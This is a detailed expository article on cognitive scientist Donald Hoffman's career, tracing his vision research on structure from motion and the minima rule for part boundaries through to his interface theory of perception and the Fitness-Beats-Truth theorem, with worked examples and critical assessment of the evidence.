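# Donald Hoffman's career: from vision research at MIT to a theory of consciousness at UC Irvine

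## How did Hoffman come to study vision at MIT, and what did he learn there?

Donald D. Hoffman is an American cognitive scientist and a professor emeritus at the University of California, Irvine. He earned his PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1983, joined Irvine the same year, and won two major awards for research on how people see shape and motion. After writing a popular book, *Visual Intelligence* (1998), he came to argue that perception hides reality and that consciousness is fundamental. In 2026 he co-founded the Trace Institute to develop that theory.

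In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *The Evolutionary Argument Against Reality*, Hoffman recalled that as a teenager he wanted to know whether people are machines. His reading in science suggested that they are, but he heard at church that they are not, so he decided to work it out for himself. He eventually went to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to pursue the question, and there he studied machine perception, the attempt to make computers see. Vision researchers had recently begun to succeed with mathematical models of particular visual abilities. Hoffman told Tim Ferriss, in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, that at MIT in the early 1980s it "wasn't really appropriate for graduate students to talk about consciousness," the subject of his later work.

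According to Hoffman's CV, *Vita* (2018), he took a BA in quantitative psychology at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1978. From that year until 1983 he was a member of the technical staff and a project engineer at Hughes Aircraft in El Segundo, California. Those dates overlap with his doctorate, probably because the company was supporting him as a student while it employed him, through fellowships for his bachelor's, master's and doctoral studies. In 1983 he finished his PhD in computational psychology, worked as a research scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and became an assistant professor at Irvine. Nautilus' *Turning the Psychedelic Experience into a Math Problem* (2026) describes him as working in artificial intelligence at MIT "for many decades", but the CV shows only a doctorate and one short research post there.

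Hoffman had two advisers at MIT, David Marr and Whitman Richards. Marr was a pioneer of using ideas from artificial intelligence to explain how brains see. Hoffman told the podcaster Nick Jikomes that the aim of computational psychology was to get beyond "paper and pencil stories about the brain" and build precise mathematical models that could be tested against data from neuroscience and psychology. Marr died of leukemia while Hoffman was his student. A footnote in Marr (1982), a posthumous paper on moving shapes written with Lucia Vaina, gives the date as 17 November 1980. Hoffman had finished his BA in 1978, so he can have worked under Marr for little more than two years. The laboratory issued Hoffman's memo *Inferring Shape from Motion Fields* (1980) that December.

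Richards seems to have supervised the doctorate to completion, since his is the only name besides Hoffman's in the library record of the thesis, *Representing shapes for visual recognition* (1983). Its subject was still Marr's, and the title nearly repeats a chapter heading in Marr's posthumous book on vision. Marr wanted to know what kind of description of a shape would let someone recognise it again, and he had three criteria for a good one. It should be easy to compute from an image. It should cover a large class of shapes and give each a single description, whatever the viewpoint, because otherwise one must also decide whether two descriptions belong to the same shape. And it should show the similarity between like shapes without losing their differences. Hoffman and Richards's best-known answer, the minima rule for dividing shapes into parts, grew out of this work.

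### Marr's approach to seeing

Marr (1977) wrote in *Representing Visual Information* that vision is the construction of "efficient symbolic descriptions from images of the world". The computational approach he built on that idea separates three levels of analysis. At the level of computational theory, a researcher asks what problem the visual system solves and why that problem has a solution. At the level of representation and algorithm, the researcher asks how the system encodes its input and output, and what procedure turns one into the other. At the level of hardware, the researcher asks how neurons or the parts of a computer carry out that procedure.

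Structure from motion, for example, is the ability to see an object's solid shape from the way its image moves. The computational theory would be a proof that a certain number of views of a certain number of points, together with an assumption about how objects move, leave only one possible shape. An algorithm would be one of possibly several ways to solve the equations, and the hardware might be a patch of cortex. *The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Hildreth and Koch, 1986), an MIT memo, covers motion perception in this order, from computational theory to neuronal mechanisms. This approach probably appealed to a student who wondered whether people are machines, because a theory at the upper two levels applies equally to a brain and to a computer. Most of Hoffman's early papers belong to the top level, since they prove what someone could in principle work out from an image.

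Such proofs are necessary because seeing is an inverse problem. The viewer has to work back from a flat image to a scene in depth, and many scenes could have produced the same image. In *The Computation of Structure from Fixed-Axis Motion*, Hoffman and Bennett (1986) explained that all the points along a line of sight land on a single point of the retina, so the image loses depth. Movement alone does not restore it, because the image also loses any motion along the line of sight, and infinitely many moving scenes remain compatible with the same changing image.

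The British psychologist Richard Gregory described a simple case in *Perceptual illusions and brain models*. A vane, like the sail of a windmill, turns slowly in front of a lamp, and the viewer sees only its shadow on a screen. Nothing in the shadow shows which side of the vane is the front. People see it turn one way, then spontaneously the other, and at times they see no rotation, just a flat shape growing and shrinking. The shadow's behaviour does not change when their perception does. Gregory argued that these are alternative interpretations of one image, and that only one of them is correct.

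And yet most of the time people see one scene, and see it without effort. Marr's explanation was that vision relies on constraints, assumptions about the world that rule out most of the candidates. Rigidity is the standard example. If the points of an object keep their distances from one another as the object moves, then most of the arrangements in depth that would fit the image drop out. Shimon Ullman proved in 1979 how far this goes: three views of four points that move rigidly, and do not all lie in one plane, are enough to recover their arrangement in depth. (His views, like those in the rest of this section, are orthographic, meaning that the lines of sight are parallel and distant things do not look smaller.)

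A constraint is useful only to the extent that it fits the world. Jepson, Richards and Knill argued in *Modal Structure and Reliable Inference* that the senses can be reliably informative because physical forces and living processes give matter a structure that supports inference, rather than leaving it scattered at random. Hoffman (1983) presented the same idea to readers of *Scientific American* in *The Interpretation of Visual Illusions*, explaining that vision resolves ambiguous images using rules of inference that exploit regularities in the external world.

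On this account, perception is normally veridical, meaning that it correctly represents properties of a world that exists whether or not anyone is looking. But the argument shows only that if objects really are rigid, a viewer who assumes rigidity will recover their true shape. It depends on the assumption that a world of moving objects exists. Hoffman worked under that assumption as a student and rejected it much later.

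### The walking figure

"The interpretation of biological motion", which Hoffman published with Bruce Flinchbaugh in *Biological Cybernetics* in 1982, is the paper that best shows what he learned. It started from a famous demonstration by the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson, who in the 1970s showed people films in which a walking person appeared only as a few bright spots, one at each main joint. A single frame looks like scattered dots, but people see somebody walking once the dots move.

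Ullman's theorem cannot explain this, because it requires four dots on the same rigid object, and a walking body bends at every joint. The thigh keeps its length, but it has only two dots, one at the hip and one at the knee.

Suppose we have three snapshots of the hip and the knee, and in each we measure where the knee is relative to the hip. The image gives the sideways distance *x* and the vertical distance *y*. It does not give the depth *z*, how much nearer or farther the knee is than the hip. Over three snapshots that makes three unknowns: z₁, z₂ and z₃. Thighs do not stretch, so

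x₁² + y₁² + z₁² = x₂² + y₂² + z₂² = x₃² + y₃² + z₃²

This gives two equations for three unknowns. For almost any large enough value of z₁, there are sizes of z₂ and z₃ that satisfy both equations. A short thigh swinging roughly parallel to the screen could therefore produce exactly the same dots as a much longer one pointing steeply towards the viewer.

Hoffman and Flinchbaugh looked to anatomy for the missing equation. When an animal walks, its limbs do not flail about in every direction. For anatomical reasons each one tends to swing in a single plane for some time. Their planarity assumption is that the limb segment behind the dots is moving in this way. In the notation above, the three hip-to-knee lines must lie in one plane, which gives

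z₁(x₂y₃ − x₃y₂) + z₂(x₃y₁ − x₁y₃) + z₃(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁) = 0

Now there are three equations for three unknowns. The group around Richards specialized in this kind of counting, and Hoffman's CV lists a paper from the same year, written with Richards and J. Rubin, called "Equation counting and the interpretation of sensory data".

The geometry gives this problem a single answer, which having as many equations as unknowns would not guarantee. A thigh swinging in a plane carries the knee along part of a circle around the hip, and a circle seen at a slant looks like an ellipse. An ellipse whose centre we already know (the hip) has only three adjustable numbers, so three positions of the knee normally fix it. Its longest half-axis is the true length of the thigh, because one diameter of the circle is always parallel to the screen and projection does not shorten it. The narrowness of the ellipse gives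 the slant. For example, if the thigh is 40 centimetres long and the person is walking at 60 degrees to the screen, the knee's dot travels along part of an ellipse with a half-height of 40 centimetres and a half-width of 20. The half-height is the thigh's length, and 20/40 is the cosine of 60 degrees.

The ellipse still leaves one ambiguity, because it is the same whether the walker is heading 60 degrees towards the viewer or 60 degrees away. Reversing the sign of every depth doesn't change the image. The vane's shadow is ambiguous in the same way, and no constraint of this kind can remove the ambiguity. Hoffman and Bennett therefore restated the 1982 result as allowing at most one three-dimensional interpretation, plus its reflection.

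The paper also shows that two snapshots are enough for a whole leg, with dots at the hip, knee and ankle. This leaves four unknown depths, two for the thigh and two for the shin. The constant lengths of the two segments supply two equations, and the requirement that both segments stay in a common plane supplies two more. In general, two orthographic views cannot determine the structure of a moving object, however many points it has. *The perceptual analysis of structure from motion for rotating objects*, a later paper on what people see in such displays, cites Hoffman and Flinchbaugh's planar motion as one of the special cases in which two views are enough.

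The authors used the two results to build a procedure for the whole figure. It divides the dots into pairs and triples, tests whether each group could be a limb moving in a plane, and combines the groups that pass. The procedure doesn't assume in advance that the figure is a person, whereas other researchers have supplied a model of the human body and fitted the dots to it.

The proof shows that when limbs swing in planes, as it assumes, the procedure recovers the right shape, apart from the reflection. Hoffman and Bennett later worried about false targets, their term for objects that break the assumption but happen to produce an image consistent with it. In a related problem, three points on a rigid body, they had six equations for six unknowns, and they noted that with no equations to spare, the chance of a false target is greater than zero. The planar results have no equations to spare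 either. A limb twisting out of its plane could leave three dots that happen to fit some ellipse around the hip, and the procedure would report a planar swing that never took place. A fourth snapshot would catch most such errors, because the knee would have to land on an ellipse that the first three had already fixed.

A proof cannot show whether people see walkers in this way. Hoffman and Bennett did have some evidence that people use constraints besides rigidity. Rigid objects that move jerkily give a poor impression of depth, though rigidity alone would be enough to recover their shape. People also see depth in Johansson's displays, which have too few points on any one rigid part for Ullman's theorem to apply. Both observations fit the idea that viewers also rely on regularities in how things move. Neither supports planarity in particular, since a viewer who matched the dots to a remembered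 pattern of walking would see the figure just as well.

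## What did his vision research at UC Irvine find, and what was it honoured for?

Hoffman spent his whole academic career at Irvine. According to his CV, he became an assistant professor in 1983, an associate professor in 1986 and a full professor in 1990, with each post shared between cognitive science and computer science. He spent 1995–96 as a visiting professor at Bielefeld University's centre for interdisciplinary research in Germany. Irvine also made him professor of philosophy in 1996 and professor of logic and philosophy of science in 2006. He was still a professor there in December 2018 and has since become emeritus.

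His best-known paper from these years completed work he had begun at MIT. In *Parts of recognition*, Hoffman and Richards (1984) asked how people can name an object from its shape alone, and proposed that vision first divides the shape into parts. They argued that nobody sees the whole of an object at once, so it helps to be able to recognise it from only some of its parts. Parts also help people recognise objects that bend. A stored template of an open hand is a poor match for a fist, but both have the same fingers in different arrangements.

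Marr had described shapes using a set of standard solids called generalized cylinders. Hoffman and Richards thought these suited the limbs of animals but not faces, cars or shoes. They also thought that a set large enough to cover everything would look more like "a restaurant menu than a theory of shape representation". They wanted a rule for finding the boundary between two parts without knowing what either part looks like.

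### Creases and the minima rule

The rule is based on the sharp crease that forms when almost any two solids run into each other, such as the crease around a candle pushed into a cake. Very close to the join, each solid fills one side of a nearly flat plane. The join is smooth only if the two planes line up exactly, and the probability of that is zero if the solids meet at random. The planes therefore cross at an angle, and together the solids fill more than half of the space around the join, so the crease always points into the object. If the planes cross at right angles, for example, the combined object fills 270 degrees and leaves a notch of 90. Mathematicians call such a crossing transversal, and Hoffman and Richards called the regularity transversality. The crease remains if either solid shifts slightly, so it can also mark the boundary of a part that moves.

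Hoffman and Richards first proposed dividing a surface along every concave crease. Their argument has a gap, since a nose was never a separate object pushed into a face. They replied that transversality isn't a theory of how parts form. But it shows only that joined things have creases, and the rule needs the reverse, that creases mark parts. In a footnote, they say such a reversal requires false targets to be vanishingly rare, as they are under Ullman's theorem. The paper has no comparable result for noses, and it is hard to see what one would measure, because they treat "part" as a mental category, though one based on a regularity of nature. The case for the rule therefore depends mostly on whether it picks out the parts people see.

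Most objects have no creases, so Hoffman and Richards imagined stretching a taut skin over a crease. The crease becomes the place where the surface bends inward most sharply. An outline's curvature is large where the line bends tightly and zero where it is straight. They counted it as positive where the figure bulges outward and negative where it is dented. The minima rule for outlines is to cut at each negative minimum of curvature, the point where a dent is sharpest.

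Take the three-lobed curve r = 1 + 0.3 cos 3θ, where r is the distance from the centre in the direction θ. It reaches out to 1.3 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and comes in to 0.7 at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. At all six of these points the general formula for curvature reduces to

κ = (r − r″) / r², where r″ = −2.7 cos 3θ

At 60 degrees r is 0.7 and r″ is 2.7, so the curvature is −2/0.49, or about −4.1. The dents at 180 and 300 degrees have the same value. At the tip of a lobe r is 1.3 and r″ is −2.7, which gives 4/1.69, or about +2.4. Curvature falls steadily from each tip to the next dent, so there are no other minima. The rule therefore cuts the outline at the bottom of each dent, dividing it into three lobes.

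The rule for surfaces is more complicated because a surface can bend differently in different directions. At any point, it curves most in one direction and least in another, at right angles to the first. Following either direction from point to point traces a line across the surface. The full minima rule cuts wherever the curvature along such a line reaches a negative minimum. On a turned table leg, one set of lines runs around the leg in circles. The curvature is constant along each circle, so these lines produce no cuts. The other set runs lengthwise, following the leg's profile, and produces cuts that form rings around the leg's narrowest grooves, in the same places where the outline rule would cut the profile.

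The Dutch researchers Koenderink and van Doorn had already proposed a different boundary, based on the product of the two curvatures, but Hoffman and Richards had a counterexample. A sheet of paper bent into waves is straight in one direction, so the product is zero everywhere on it. The Dutch proposal therefore puts no boundaries between the waves, though people see them as parts.

A viewer must also infer the solid object from its flat outline. Hoffman and Richards argued that a sharp notch in a silhouette nearly always comes from a part boundary on the object. The exception they discussed is a doughnut seen at a slant, whose silhouette can have two notches where the rule finds no boundary. They proved one special case, only sketched a general proof, and gave a way to recognise the doughnut's notches from the image. They left open how vision could reliably measure curvature minima in a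 noisy image, and at what scale, since a nose is part of a face and a wart may be part of the nose.

### Why the parts change when figure and ground swap

The best evidence in the 1984 paper comes from ambiguous pictures. A dent in the figure is a bulge in the background, so every curvature changes sign when a viewer swaps the two. The old negative minima become positive maxima, so the cuts between parts have to move.

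Suppose the three-lobed curve is the edge of a hole cut in a sheet of card, and the card is now the figure. The curvature becomes +4.1 at 60, 180 and 300 degrees and −2.4 at the old tips. All three cuts therefore move to the tips, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, although the curve itself hasn't changed. Each part is now a blunt tongue of card that extends into the hole between the tips of two neighbouring lobes.

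The same thing happens in the picture that looks like either a goblet or two faces in profile, which Hoffman and Richards traced to an 1819 book on shells. When a viewer sees faces, the minima separate the forehead, nose, upper lip, lower lip and chin. When a viewer sees the goblet, they separate the base, sections of the stem, the bowl and its lip. This counts against rival rules from other researchers, some of whom proposed cutting at inflections, where a curve changes from bulging to dented, and others at both maxima and minima. Those points stay in place when figure and ground swap, so these rules would give the faces and the goblet the same parts.

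By comparison, when a drawing can look like a rabbit or a duck, the animal changes but the figure remains the figure, so under the rule, the boundaries between parts should stay in place. They do, and the rabbit's ears become the duck's bill with no change in where the part begins. Hoffman and Richards also reported a small experiment in which people compared two half-moon shapes with an original. One had a mirror-reversed edge with two of its parts swapped, while the other kept exactly the original edge but swapped figure and ground. Nearly everyone judged the first to be more like the original. The paper does not say how many people took part.

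### How well has the rule held up?

Hoffman tested it more formally with his Irvine colleagues Myron Braunstein and Asad Saidpour in 1989. De Winter and Wagemans (2006) describe the three experiments in *Segmentation of object outlines into parts*. The shapes were eight meaningless solids, like objects turned on a lathe, which moving dots made visible in depth so that it was clear which side was the figure. In the first experiment, 13 people saw a solid and then picked out a piece of it from four candidates. One candidate lay between two minima. Another lay between two maxima, and would be a natural part only if figure and ground were swapped. The other two did not come from the solid. People chose a piece of the solid 75 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent of those choices were the piece between minima, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had no preference.

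In the second experiment, with 17 people, only one candidate on each trial came from the solid, either a minima piece or a maxima piece. Accuracy fell to 40 per cent, and the kind of piece made no significant difference. The experimenters explained this by noting that almost half the participants admitted to deliberately swapping figure and ground when they could not find a suitable piece. That is plausible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation. In the third experiment, eight people marked the boundaries themselves. They used minima and maxima to different extents and did not use inflections. Together, the experiments favour the rule over cutting at inflections, but they are small, and the preference for minima in the first is moderate.

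The minima rule also doesn't specify how to join the points it identifies. On the three-lobed curve, those points are the three dents. Straight lines from dent to dent would cut off three lobes and leave a triangle in the middle, while lines from each dent to the centre would divide the whole shape into three larger lobes. Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman acknowledged in 1999 that the rule does not specify the cuts, and therefore does not specify the parts. They added a short-cut rule that, other things being equal, people prefer the shortest cuts. Five experiments, using crosses and L-shapes, mostly supported this. An L has only one dent, at the inside of the elbow, so the cut has to run from there to a point that is not a minimum.

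Some parts are also more noticeable than others. Hoffman and Singh (1997), in *Salience of visual parts*, proposed that this depends on at least three things: the part's size relative to the whole object, how far it sticks out, and how strong its boundaries are. They presented evidence that these factors affect which side of an edge people see as the figure. The 1984 paper had already suggested that a boundary is stronger the more negative its curvature. By that measure, the three lobes have stronger boundaries (−4.1) than the tongues of card (−2.4), which is one reason to expect people to see a three-lobed object before they see a hole.

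De Winter and Wagemans, at the University of Leuven, ran a much larger independent test. They gave each of 201 psychology students 22 outlines of everyday objects, from a set of 88, and asked them to draw lines dividing each outline into its important parts. Conditions were not ideal, as the students did this in a cinema after two hours of lectures. The researchers discarded 21 per cent of the data, which left 10,773 cuts.

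Participants cut most often at negative minima. About 70 per cent of the cut ends lay close to a minimum, a maximum or an inflection. After a correction for how often each kind of point occurs, minima accounted for 73 per cent of those ends on easily recognised objects and 70 per cent on obscure ones. Participants cut more often at sharper minima, as the idea of boundary strength implies, but the correlation was only 0.29.

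But only 22 per cent of the cuts joined two minima, and about a third had no minimum at either end. The first figure isn't much of a problem for the 1984 rule, which didn't specify how points pair up. The second is more of a problem. Careless drawing may explain some of it, because students who cut at an inflection usually had a minimum close by. But De Winter and Wagemans also found cases that geometry alone doesn't explain. A rhinoceros's hanging tail has a clear dent on one side only, and people cut it off anyway. On a door key, the four main boundary points could be joined lengthwise or crosswise by lines of about equal length, so the short-cut rule doesn't favour either. Most students cut crosswise, separating the handle from the part that goes into the lock, probably because they knew what keys are for. Students also made more cuts, and agreed more about where to put them, when they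 recognised the object.

Hoffman and Richards proposed that vision divides objects into parts before recognising them. Students who divide up an object with a pencil after trying to name it can't show what vision does in the first fraction of a second. Visual search experiments test the idea more directly. In *Early computation of part structure*, Xu and Singh (2002) compared shapes divided at their minima with shapes divided elsewhere. People quickly found one shape with the wrong divisions among many with the right ones, but the reverse search was slow, as one would expect if vision cuts at minima automatically. Singh was Hoffman's regular co-author, so this support isn't fully independent, but a review by Singh and Hoffman (2001) lists supporting results from other laboratories. Hulleman, te Winkel and Boselie found that a shape with a concave corner stands out among shapes with convex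 corners, while the reverse search is slow. Baylis and Driver found that people detect symmetry between the two sides of a shape more easily than repetition. The minima rule can explain this, because mirror-image sides have dents in matching places, whereas if one side repeats the other, a dent on the left corresponds to a bulge on the right.

None of these findings requires the visual system to divide shapes exactly at negative minima. A system that was merely sensitive to concave corners would produce the search results too. In *Attending to the parts of a single object*, Vecera called the evidence that people break shapes into parts substantial, but that is a weaker claim than saying they do it at negative minima. De Winter and Wagemans arrived at a framework in which minima are the main local cue, and symmetry, distance and knowledge of the object also influence where people divide a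 shape.

### How many dots and how many views?

Hoffman continued to work on structure from motion at Irvine, where he could test the theorems against human vision. In 1989 he, Bruce Bennett and others proved that if four points are not moving rigidly, almost certainly no rigid object could have produced two views of them. Two views are therefore enough to detect that something is rigid, but not to determine its shape. The solutions form a continuous family even though there are as many equations as unknowns. Six distances between the points must stay constant, and there are six unknown depths (three in each view, measured from the fourth point).

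Braunstein, Hoffman and Pollick (1990), in *Discriminating rigid from nonrigid motion*, tested whether people can tell the two kinds of motion apart. In an earlier experiment by Braunstein, Hoffman and others, people had done better than the theoretical limit, possibly because two pictures of the same object tend to look alike even as flat images. The new design prevented that kind of shortcut. Six people watched four, five or six dots alternate between two positions. In the rigid displays, all the dots turned about one axis. In the nonrigid displays, each dot turned by the same angle about its own axis, so no single dot's movement showed which kind of display it was.

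With four dots, four of the six people did better than chance, and with five dots all of them did. Braunstein and colleagues concluded that people do "extremely well", meaning that they need hardly more information than the theoretical minimum. In absolute terms the performance was modest, since the average score with four dots corresponds to about 60 per cent correct for someone with no bias towards either answer. One of the six people was Pollick himself.

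A further experiment asked four people to detect a rigid group of four dots among stray ones. Their average sensitivity score, where zero means guessing, fell from 0.97 with no stray dots to 0.54 with one and 0.40 with four. If people used rigidity to pick objects out of a moving scene, one extra dot should not have caused them so much trouble. The experimenters suspected that participants were noticing non-rigid motion rather than finding rigid groups. People can use some of the information that the theorem describes in the images, but the experiment gives little reason to think that they separate one moving object from another by rigidity alone.

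### Awards, grants and work for industry

In 1989, six years after Hoffman arrived at Irvine, the American Psychological Association gave him its Distinguished Scientific Award for an Early Career Contribution to Psychology, in the field of sensation and perception. In 1994 the National Academy of Sciences gave him a Troland Research Award, worth $35,000. Most of what he had published by then was about how people see shape and motion, and the phrase "the interface theory of perception" first appears in a title on his publication list in 2009. The awards are good evidence that other scientists valued his vision research, but they can't be endorsements of a theory he had not yet published.

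Federal agencies had funded the same research. Between 1984 and 1988, Hoffman won five grants as leader or co-leader, worth about $1.4 million in total, from the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the Department of Defense. Their subjects included object recognition and the recovery of three-dimensional shape from moving images. In 2001, the National Science Foundation awarded him another $387,000 to study the role of parts in seeing objects.

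He also applied vision science in industry. With Burkard Wördenweber and two others he wrote *Automotive Lighting and Human Vision* (2007), and he taught at a summer school run by Paderborn University and the car-lighting manufacturer Hella. Procter & Gamble gave $100,000 for his vision research in 2008, and the clothing company VF Corporation gave $81,730 in 2012. He gave talks on vision and attractiveness at VF and at Wrangler, one of its jeans brands. His CV lists a patent application called "Anatomy shading for garments", with filings in the United States, Europe, China, Japan and four other places. Judging by the title, the garments would have light and dark areas that change the apparent shape of the body underneath, which would be a commercial use of the inverse problem.

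## How did he move from saying that we construct what we see to saying that perception hides reality?

In *Visual Intelligence* (1998), Hoffman told general readers that people construct what they see. Seeing is an inverse problem because many scenes could produce the same image, so the visual system must build the one a person sees. He proposed that it follows rules to do this, and that children are born with some of them, much as the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children are born with rules of grammar. Kirkus Reviews counted 20 rules for shape, eight for colour and seven for motion in the book. The minima rule is one of the rules for shape.

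Rule 1 is to interpret a straight line in an image as a straight line in space. Rule 2 is to interpret the tips of two lines as touching in space if they coincide in the image. In the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube, any line could be the image of a wire that bends towards and away from the viewer, and any two lines that meet on the page could be far apart in depth. The two rules exclude these possibilities. They leave straight edges joined at corners, but the corners could still be at any depth, so viewers need further rules to see the flat drawing as a cube.

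The rules can also mislead. The devil's triangle is a drawing of three solid bars that all seem to join at right angles, which no triangle can do. A model with a gap between two of the bars can produce the same image from one viewpoint. A viewer following rule 2 sees those two bars as joined, and so sees an object that could not exist.

The book left open how well the construction matches the world. As with transversality, the coincidence that would break rule 2 is rare, so a viewer who follows the rule will usually be right. On this reading, vision arrives at the truth by constructing what we see. Amitabha Mukerjee read the book this way in his notes, book excerptise's *Visual intelligence*, where he wrote that our visual intelligence almost always gives the valid interpretation. But in the last chapter, "Peeking Behind the Icons", Hoffman distinguishes two senses of "see", according to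 Kirkus, and asks how what we interact with is related to what vision constructs. That distinction allowed him to ask whether the two are alike at all.

Reviewers mostly liked the book. W. W. Norton's page for *Visual Intelligence* quotes *Nature* on its "sheer intellectual excitement". Michael Brady, a professor of information engineering at Oxford, was much more critical in his 1999 Times Higher Education review, *You are a creative genius*. He admired the pictures but thought that a "big bag of rules" was not a theory of vision. Rule 6, for example, is to see a curve as the rim of a surface "where possible", but the book never explains when that is. In many of its examples two rules conflict, and Hoffman gave no way to decide between them. This is a fair complaint against a student of Marr, because Marr expected an explanation of vision to include a procedure.

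### The change of mind

In 2002 Hoffman, Bennett and the mathematician Chetan Prakash published a chapter called "Perception and evolution". Six years later the website Edge asked scientists what they had changed their minds about, and Hoffman (2008) answered in *Veridical Perception* that he used to think perception is normally veridical, or accurate. He had reasoned that creatures that see wrongly act wrongly and leave fewer offspring, so natural selection had given the visual system the right assumptions about the world. He now thought that perception is useful "because it is not veridical".

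Hoffman argued that selection rewards reproduction and that accurate perception takes time and energy, so a shortcut suited to an animal's way of life may help it reproduce more than seeing accurately would. As evidence, he pointed to mimicry, camouflage, mating errors and supernormal stimuli, which are exaggerated signals that provoke a stronger response than natural ones. *Visual Intelligence* had already described a similar shortcut. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that blackbird nestlings gape at a pair of adjacent discs, one about three times as wide as the other, as if it were a parent. This shortcut must usually work, because a nestling that mostly gaped at things other than its parents would starve. Such cases show that animals use shortcuts that can fail, but not that the shortcuts usually fail.

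The answer also compared what we see to icons on a computer screen, the comparison for which Hoffman is now best known. The icon for a file may be green, rectangular and in the middle of the screen, but the file itself has no colour or shape and isn't in the middle of the computer. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits and voltages. In his later papers, Hoffman traces this comparison to the 1998 book, so he had it ten years before he announced his change of mind. The evolutionary argument seems to have turned it into a theory.

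He named this view the interface theory of perception in 2009, and set it out at length with Manish Singh and Prakash in *Psychonomic Bulletin & Review* in 2015. The journal published commentaries alongside the article. Under the theory, space and time are our species' desktop, and physical objects are icons on it. In the handbook chapter *The Interface Theory of Perception*, Hoffman argued that correcting small errors would not make our perceptions accurate, because position, shape and momentum are the wrong vocabulary for describing reality. He quoted opponents, including Marr, who had written that people "very definitely do compute explicit properties of the real visible surfaces".

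Hoffman still thinks we should take snakes and cliffs seriously, though not literally, just as a sensible user treats a desktop icon, because dragging it to the trash could destroy months of work. But a desktop does represent some relationships correctly. It normally has one icon for each file, and files in the same folder on the screen are also in the same folder in the computer's file system. Much of the later argument is about whether perception preserves relationships of this kind.

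### What the simulations found

An organism can do better by seeing whether a resource will benefit it than by seeing how much of the resource there is. Suppose that each site holds between 0 and 100 units, with every quantity equally likely. A site gives a benefit of 1 if it holds between 25 and 75 units and nothing otherwise, because too much is as bad as too little. The organism chooses between two random sites and sees each as one of two colours. If the colours stand for "below 50" and "above 50", they don't help it choose, because half the sites of either colour are good, and it gains 0.5 on average. If they stand for "good" and "bad", it gets nothing only when both sites are bad, which happens a quarter of the time, so it gains 0.75 on average.

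The second organism's colours don't follow the order of the quantities, since 10 and 90 look the same and 50 looks different. But an organism that saw the exact quantity and knew the payoffs would also average 0.75, as would one that saw three colours for low, middle and high. Seeing payoffs works better than seeing quantities here only because the organism has so few colours.

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, studied contests of this kind. In the first, pairs of organisms from an infinite population choose among three territories, each with 1 to 100 units of food. An organism's payoff determines how common its strategy is in the next generation. Organisms with the "truth" strategy see the exact amount of food in each territory. Those with the "simple" strategy see green if the amount is above some boundary and red if it is below, and they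 always choose first because they have less to process. Each organism's payoff is also reduced for every bit of information it uses, about 20 bits for truth and 3 for simple.

The simple strategy drove the truth strategy to extinction for most boundaries. Under the published formulas, with the boundary at 58, close to the best value, simple averages about 70 units against truth, while truth players average 63 against each other. When simple is common, its players average 59 against each other, while truth averages 55 against them. Simple therefore wins even without a penalty for using information, purely because it moves first. If the order were random and there were no such penalty, truth could never do worse, since it would always take the best available territory.

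A later contest tests more directly whether perception has to resemble the world. The payoff now peaks at a quantity of 50 units and falls on both sides. Truth competes with two strategies that see only three colours. The "critical realist" has to keep the colours in the order of the quantities, so they can mean only low, middle and high. The interface strategy can use one colour for the peak, a second for the bands on either side of it and a third for both extremes. Both lose the same amount of payoff for information, but the interface strategy scores roughly three units more than the critical realist, out of about 60, whichever opponent they face. This is the paper's best evidence, because the two strategies differ only in whether perception has to respect the order of the quantities.

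The truth strategy's defeat depends on the penalties for using information. Without them, truth beats both of its rivals. The interface strategy takes over once truth's penalty exceeds about 4.3 per cent of its expected payoff, or 0.5 per cent when each territory has 30 resources. But truth's penalty is about 16 times the interface strategy's, and by the paper's formula about three-quarters of it is for knowing what each of 100 quantities is worth. An organism that saw quantities accurately but estimated their value with a simple curve would avoid most of this penalty.

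Mark and colleagues wrote that selection can drive truth to extinction, not that it always does. They added that their result might be an artifact of their particular simulations, in which organisms couldn't learn and the environment never changed. Hoffman was less careful in *Imitation and Extinction*, a 2019 essay in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, where he told readers that "seeing the truth will make you extinct."

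### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

By then Hoffman also had a theorem. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a 2017 manuscript by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues that was published in a journal in 2021, removed the penalty for using information and compared two strategies. Both use the same percepts, each of which may correspond to many states of the world, and the same information about each state's probability and payoff. The Truth strategy finds the most probable state for each percept and chooses the percept whose most probable state has the highest payoff. The Fitness-only strategy averages the payoff over every state that could correspond to a percept, weighted by probability, and chooses the percept with the highest average.

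The authors give an example with three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3. The best food is rare, with a prior probability of 1/7, and the others have 3/7 each. Suppose the organism can detect only two smells. The first comes from the best food a quarter of the time, from the second food three-quarters of the time and from the third a quarter of the time. Otherwise, a food gives off the second smell. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of the three foods are

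first smell: 1/13, 9/13, 3/13, with an average payoff of 5

second smell: 1/5, 1/5, 3/5, with an average payoff of 6.6

The Truth strategy identifies the first smell as the second food, worth 4, and the second smell as the third food, worth 3, so it chooses the first smell and averages 5. The Fitness-only strategy chooses the second smell and averages 6.6.

The theorem covers all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities. With |X| percepts, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, and so takes over a large population, is at least

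(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

This is zero for three percepts, 7/9 for ten and about 0.98 for a hundred.

Part of the theorem is true by definition, since no strategy can get a higher average payoff than the one that always chooses the highest average. The rest depends on how often the two strategies make the same first choice. Prakash and colleagues counted *n* ways of agreeing, divided by the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of percepts, and got a probability of 2/(*n* − 1). But this treats the two choices as unrelated, when both depend on the same payoffs. If only one state lies behind each percept, it is also the most probable state, so the two strategies always agree and the probability of strict dominance is zero however many percepts there are. The bound is plausible only when many states lie behind each percept and their payoffs vary so erratically that the payoff of the most probable state poorly predicts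 the others.

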